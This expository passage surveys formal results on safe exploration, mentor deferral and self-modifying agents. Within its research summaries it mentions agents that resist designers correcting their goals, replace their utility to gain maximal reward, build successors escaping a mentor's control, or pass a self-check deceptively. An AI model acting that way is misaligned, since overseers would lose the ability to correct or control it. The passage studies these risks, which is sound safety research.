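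The proof assumes that the true environment is computable and contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's expected future reward doesn't approach the maximum. For a strongly optimal agent, the proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that destruction remains accessible, but the agent follows the dangerous plan only n times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent follows the plan once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
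3. The agent never does follow the plan again, so it behaves in the same way and earns the same rewards in both environments.
4. In the second environment, it therefore keeps passing up the maximum reward, and the gap between its value and the best possible value doesn't shrink to zero.
5. The second environment is also computable, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all. An agent that is must follow the dangerous plan infinitely often.
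6. Each attempt destroys it with probability at least p, so its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to zero.

Leike and Hutter's agent never tests its belief in a hell, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing for a heaven, however many times it has failed to find one. One of the researchers who proved the theorem wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't expect to and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

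"Incapacitated" is a debatable word for the other possibility. Cohen and colleagues accept that it doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. They argue that a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of ability before destruction became impossible, since even a pen can be lethal. That is plausible for an agent acting freely in the physical world. But an agent that had permanently moved somewhere safe would also count as incapacitated, even though it might not care about the abilities it had lost.

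### Less ambitious goals

One reader commenting on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the theorem, objected that nobody needs to do well in universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Another reader asked why an agent shouldn't do what is best on average according to its prior. Cohen answered that almost every policy is best according to some prior, so this goal doesn't determine how much an agent should explore.

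Even a sensible prior can lead an agent to stop exploring too soon. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one act always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it never starts giving 1. If rewards at each step are worth 10% less than those at the step before, trying the second act at the start is worth at least 0.5875, while never trying it is worth 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 is now 102/103, so another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent therefore stops trying the second act, and will not discover the higher reward if it becomes available at step 150.

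Most research on learning assumes that no mistake is fatal, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out. Some of it assumes that an agent can recover from any error, or that the agent is reset from time to time. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses two possible worlds to show why some assumption is necessary. In one, act A gives a reward of 1 at every step and act B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the acts are reversed. Whatever an agent does, if it doesn't know which world it is in, it has at least a 50% chance of ruin in one of them.

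An agent may be able to avoid the guess if it can safely do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that sees a new situation in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but may be hugely negative. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation, and that the reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. The algorithm acts only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and stops acting wherever the evidence already shows harm. This distance is larger when the agent expects to operate for longer, because it can then tolerate a larger mistake. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, the agent's average loss per round, compared with the best choices, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

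Liaw and Plaut also show that in some problems no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee a small average loss. Suppose an agent has 1,000 rounds, and every situation is so unfamiliar that acting might gain it 1 or lose it 999. It may miss out on a total of 1,000 if it never acts, but acting even once to find out may lose it 999.

### Learning from a mentor

People rarely have to guess in this way, because they can learn from others. In a comment below *Open problems regarding counterfactuals*, Kosoy notes that parents teach children that a hot stove is dangerous, and that adults can draw on the accumulated knowledge of civilisation, which helps them explore safely. Kosoy concedes that humanity as a whole still had to acquire this knowledge somehow, and suggests that it could because the universe happens to be fairly safe, since for most of history it was hard for one person to do irreparable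 damage to all of humanity.

A group can also learn from mistakes that kill some of its members, as long as the members don't all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 100 agents tries a fatal act with probability 1%, and the others can see what happens. If they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one tries it and the rest learn that it is fatal, and practically no chance that everybody dies. If they are copies that share a random source, there is a 99% chance that nobody learns anything and a 1% chance that they all die.

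Kosoy models the parent as an advisor to whom the agent may hand any decision. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some minimum chance of taking the best act. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling in which it keeps to each hypothesis it picks for a while. It takes an act itself only if the advisor might take the same act under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it lets the advisor decide. In the example with two worlds, the agent learns which act is the trap by watching the advisor once.

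The agent does not need to ask for help forever. If its planning horizon becomes 16 times longer, Kosoy's bound on its total loss grows only eightfold, and the bound on the number of times it asks for help roughly doubles. Some risk remains because the agent discards very improbable hypotheses, one of which may be true. The proof requires a finite number of hypotheses and states.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same one twice. The agent asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and applies what it learns to similar ones. The paper compares the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same state, so an agent that falls into a trap can't count as successful. The agent's average shortfall per step and the frequency of its requests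 both shrink towards zero, but the shortfall may shrink very slowly if situations differ in many ways. Ignoring constant factors, after a million steps the bound on the average shortfall is 3% of its initial size if situations differ along one dimension, and 53% if they differ along ten.

In the most general environments, safe exploration does not guarantee that an agent is safe when it isn't exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor, handing over control more often when it expects to learn more. The frequency of handovers falls to zero, and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing an inescapable trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7% of its moves and earned more reward than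 the mentor. It also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But the theory doesn't rule out that Mentee will misjudge an unfamiliar situation and walk into a trap on its own.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this by making the agent judge each plan by its worst result among the most probable models of the world. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen counts against this model. A pessimistic enough agent therefore counts it among the models it considers and avoids causing the event, or defers to the mentor if every plan looks equally hopeless. The model is the ruin hypothesis from Leike and Hutter's example, used deliberately as a safeguard. The mentor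 can still refute it by causing the event, if nothing terrible follows.

The designers don't have to list the events they fear, but the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of one in a million to the model in which an event brings ruin. The theorem then guarantees a 99% chance that the agent won't be the first to cause that event only if the models it considers cover all but one hundred-millionth of its belief. Such an agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the reward is 1 for choosing heads and 1/2 for choosing tails, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

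Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result from a simpler agent. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once it is getting high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose by trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the best plan the agent can find has an expected value of −1 or less. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of getting −L forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

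The agent also lets a mentor take over at random, with probability 1/t^(1/3) at step t. The expected number of these random takeovers is about 15,000 over the first million steps, and it grows without limit. An agent that explored by itself at this rate would have no chance of surviving forever if its experiments were fatal. The mentor chooses the exploratory acts, so the agent is as safe during them as the mentor is. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own choices never cause an event with a simple description before a mentor has caused it. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the description.

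The guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones, so the agent may never achieve something new that its mentors can't. Like AIXI, the agent is an ideal that no computer can run exactly. Someone must also supply mentors who know what is safe. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might create a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

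## Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that creates a successor or changes its own program chooses what will make its later decisions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by having this power if it foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the results by its present goals. This result does not hold for an agent that makes small errors when it chooses.

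In their model, each act has one part that affects the world and another that names the plan that will choose the next act. An agent that names its current plan stays as it is. Every agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and utility n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The most discounted utility an agent can expect from any step onwards is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

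Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its goal of winning with one that gives it a utility of 1 whatever happens. If it judged the future by the goals it would have after the change, it would give the change the highest possible value. If it judges by its present goals, it leaves them alone, because it expects its successor to play badly. An agent might also wrongly assume that it will keep following its present plan after any change. It would then see no difference between a harmless change and a ruinous one, and might make either.

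The proof for an agent that avoids both mistakes goes as follows.

1. The agent starts with the best possible plan, judged by its present goals.
2. Suppose that it considers a successor that would act worse than this plan after something the agent may observe next. The successor can't make up for this elsewhere, because no plan does better than the best one.
3. The agent gives a positive probability to everything it may observe, so it expects less from this successor than from keeping its plan and doing the same thing in the world.
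4. A perfect agent therefore rejects the successor. It accepts only changes that leave its behaviour equally good, such as a rewrite that runs faster.
5. Any successor it accepts also chooses perfectly by the original goals, so the same argument applies to that successor's choice, and so on.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar result earlier for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain from it. Everitt and colleagues also cover agents that break ties arbitrarily.

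The theorem allows a successor to behave badly in situations that the agent's own acts will never lead to. This is harmless if the agent never makes mistakes, but a slip could put it in such a situation. The theorem also assumes that the world doesn't respond to the modification itself, which rules out a predictor that reads the agent's code. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that a CDT agent would not endorse CDT in Newcomb's problem, since it would turn itself into a one-boxer before the prediction if it could.

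Keeping the same goals isn't always desirable either. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps its goals will resist designers who want to correct them, and may remove its own exploration if exploring lowers its expected utility. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue one of its goals. This argument challenges the idea that every rational agent will judge by its present goals, but it doesn't affect the proof, which assumes that the agent does.

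### Four imperfect agents

Tětek and colleagues used this model but made the agent imperfect in four ways. The table gives the most each agent can lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could still do, with the loss valued at step t. Γ is the correct discount factor for an agent that wrongly uses γ, and k is the number of steps over which γ halves the weight of a reward (about 6.6 for γ = 0.9).

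| The agent's imperfection | Bound on the loss | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices may fall short by up to ε in total value | The smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Its goals misjudge the utility of each step by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
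| It discounts by γ instead of Γ | About (2Γᵏ − 1)/(1 − Γ) | 0.84 if Γ = 0.91 |

Only the bound in the top row grows with time. The other three agents always choose the option that is best by their own judgment, so by Everitt and colleagues' theorem they never accept a successor that looks worse to them. An agent that starts with slightly wrong goals can lose up to 2ε per step, but its goals are no worse at step 1,000 than at the start.

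Wrong beliefs do more damage because errors build up over the length of the agent's forecast. Its joint probabilities for the next n observations may be off by up to 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. But discounting limits the effect, and a forecast made at step 1,000 is no worse than one made at step 1.

An agent with γ = 0.9 gives the next 6.6 steps as much total weight as all later steps. In the worst case, it accepts a gain of 1 per step for those 6.6 steps followed by a loss of 1 per step forever, because it values the two equally. Under the correct discount factor, the later steps have more total weight, so the agent takes a net loss, which is the bound in the bottom row.

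### How a distant loss gets through

The agent in the top row is an ε-optimiser, so its errors can lose at most ε, as valued when it chooses. A loss of L from step t onwards counts for only γ^(t−1) × L at step 1, so the agent may accept it then if L is no more than ε/γ^(t−1). With γ = 0.9, this limit grows by 11% per step until it reaches the largest possible loss.

| Step | Largest loss the agent may have accepted |
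|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.026 |
| 30 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 1.75 |
| 66 | 9.42 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues show with an example that the bound is nearly exact. At each step, the agent can work for a utility of 1 or rest for 0. It chooses a chain of successors that work through step 66 and then rest forever. Discounted to step 1, the loss from resting is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the tolerance of 0.01, but by step 67 the loss is 10.

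The agent's ability to rewrite itself removes a safeguard against this loss, but the loss is possible without it, since a fixed plan to work for 66 steps and then rest would lose just as much. Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent that can't change itself chooses within ε of the best option at every step, including step 67, when it would notice that resting loses 10. For an agent that can change itself, they assume this only at the start. In the example, the successor at step 2 already misses this standard slightly, because resting from step 67 loses 0.0106 as valued at step 2. If every successor chose within ε of the best option by the original goals, the loss would never exceed ε.

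Greater accuracy delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 moves the point of total loss from step 67 to step 89, and each further tenfold cut delays it by about 22 more steps.

Payoff-sensitive errors would not help much either, because the loss from this mistake looks small to the agent when it chooses. A logit agent with λ = 1 that had to choose between a successor that works forever and one that stops after step 66 would pick the worse one 49.8% of the time. If it could choose again at step 60, it would value the loss at 4.8 and pick the worse one only 0.8% of the time.

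The same tolerance also allows losses that are improbable rather than distant. Suppose that one observation in a thousand at step 1 is unusual, and that the agent accepts a successor that is useless after such an observation. The expected loss is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, again within 0.01, but one agent in a thousand loses everything from step 2 onwards. The bound for the ε-optimiser therefore applies only to the average loss.

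The agent in Tětek and colleagues' example performs perfectly for 66 steps, so its record would show no sign of trouble. In ordinary compounding, by contrast, every generation gets slightly worse, and someone who kept good records could see the decline coming. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a system that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules per generation has lost 40% after 50 generations.

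### What the result depends on

Tětek and colleagues' bound describes the worst case for an agent that can make any change to itself at any step, without giving anything up and with nobody to correct it. They don't predict that every ε-optimiser will do this badly, and they allow that any deterioration may be much slower. They think that an agent with a more limited ability to change itself might make nearly the same changes over a longer time.

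In their slides on the paper, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" and ask for alternatives. The damage is small for somebody who cares less about later steps, since the whole loss is worth at most ε at step 1. It becomes serious if the designers care about the distant future but make the agent discount it because planning that far ahead is too difficult. Without discounting, the tolerated loss could not grow. In a task of 1,000 steps that all count equally, a loss of 0.01 counts as 0.01 whenever it happens. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying such tasks.

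Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99, with ε still at 0.01, delays the point of total loss from step 67 to step 918. But it also raises the bound for an agent whose beliefs are off by 1% from about 17% of the attainable value to nearly all of it, because the agent relies on much longer forecasts.

Random errors are less well understood. For wrong goals and wrong beliefs, Tětek and colleagues prove that independent random errors can still cause a fixed fraction of the worst-case loss. In the example, these losses are 0.05 for goals, compared with 0.2 in the worst case, and 0.11 for beliefs, compared with 1.65. They prove nothing similar for errors in choosing, where they expect the analysis to be quite different if errors are usually tiny but occasionally large.

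The agent in Tětek and colleagues' model also doesn't explicitly know its own error rate. They doubt that knowing it would necessarily make the agent more wary of changing itself, because its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more accurately about its own unreliability than about the rest of the world would be more reluctant to change itself.

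### Later work on trusting and checking successors

Demski and colleagues used updateless decision theory to look for conditions under which an agent would not want to modify itself. An agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world responds only to its behaviour, because it could achieve the same results by planning to behave as the modified agent would.

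An agent that chooses one act at a time needs a further assumption, because it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory between presses. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it does better by pressing red, and it would gain by turning itself into an agent that chooses whole plans. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption in their simplest theorem for this agent, and concede that the theorem relies too heavily on that assumption.

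An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets this agent misjudge the value of coordinating with its later choices by up to ε. If the other assumptions hold exactly, a self-modification can look at most ε better to the agent than staying unchanged. This is reassuring about the moment of choice, but the change that ruins the agent at step 67 also looks almost harmless when the agent makes it.

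A designer could instead require every change to pass an automatic check. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no program can accept every improvement and reject every other change. A proposed successor can run the check on itself, then behave badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. The result still holds if the check can use randomness and is allowed to err up to a third of the time.

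A check that tests performance within a time limit avoids this contradiction, but it doesn't detect when an agent loses the ability to solve tasks that take it longer than the limit. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, all too slowly to count, so its score is 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, every one of which passed the check, its score is 5 but it can solve only five tasks. The time limit hides this loss, much as discounting does for the ε-optimiser. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit.

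A successful first update is little evidence that later ones will succeed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two cases with the same starting agent, tests and successful first change, but the next change brings a further improvement in only one of them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether guarantees about goals and safeguards still hold after a long sequence of updates to systems based on language models.

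An agent can also damage its ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a learner that uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes. The learner may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results on the data it has. With 20 data points, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit no longer shows that the learner has found a real pattern. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps its general guarantee of learning only if a fixed limit applies to the complexity of all the models its changes could lead to. Their safeguard accepts a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the model below a complexity cap that depends on the amount of data.
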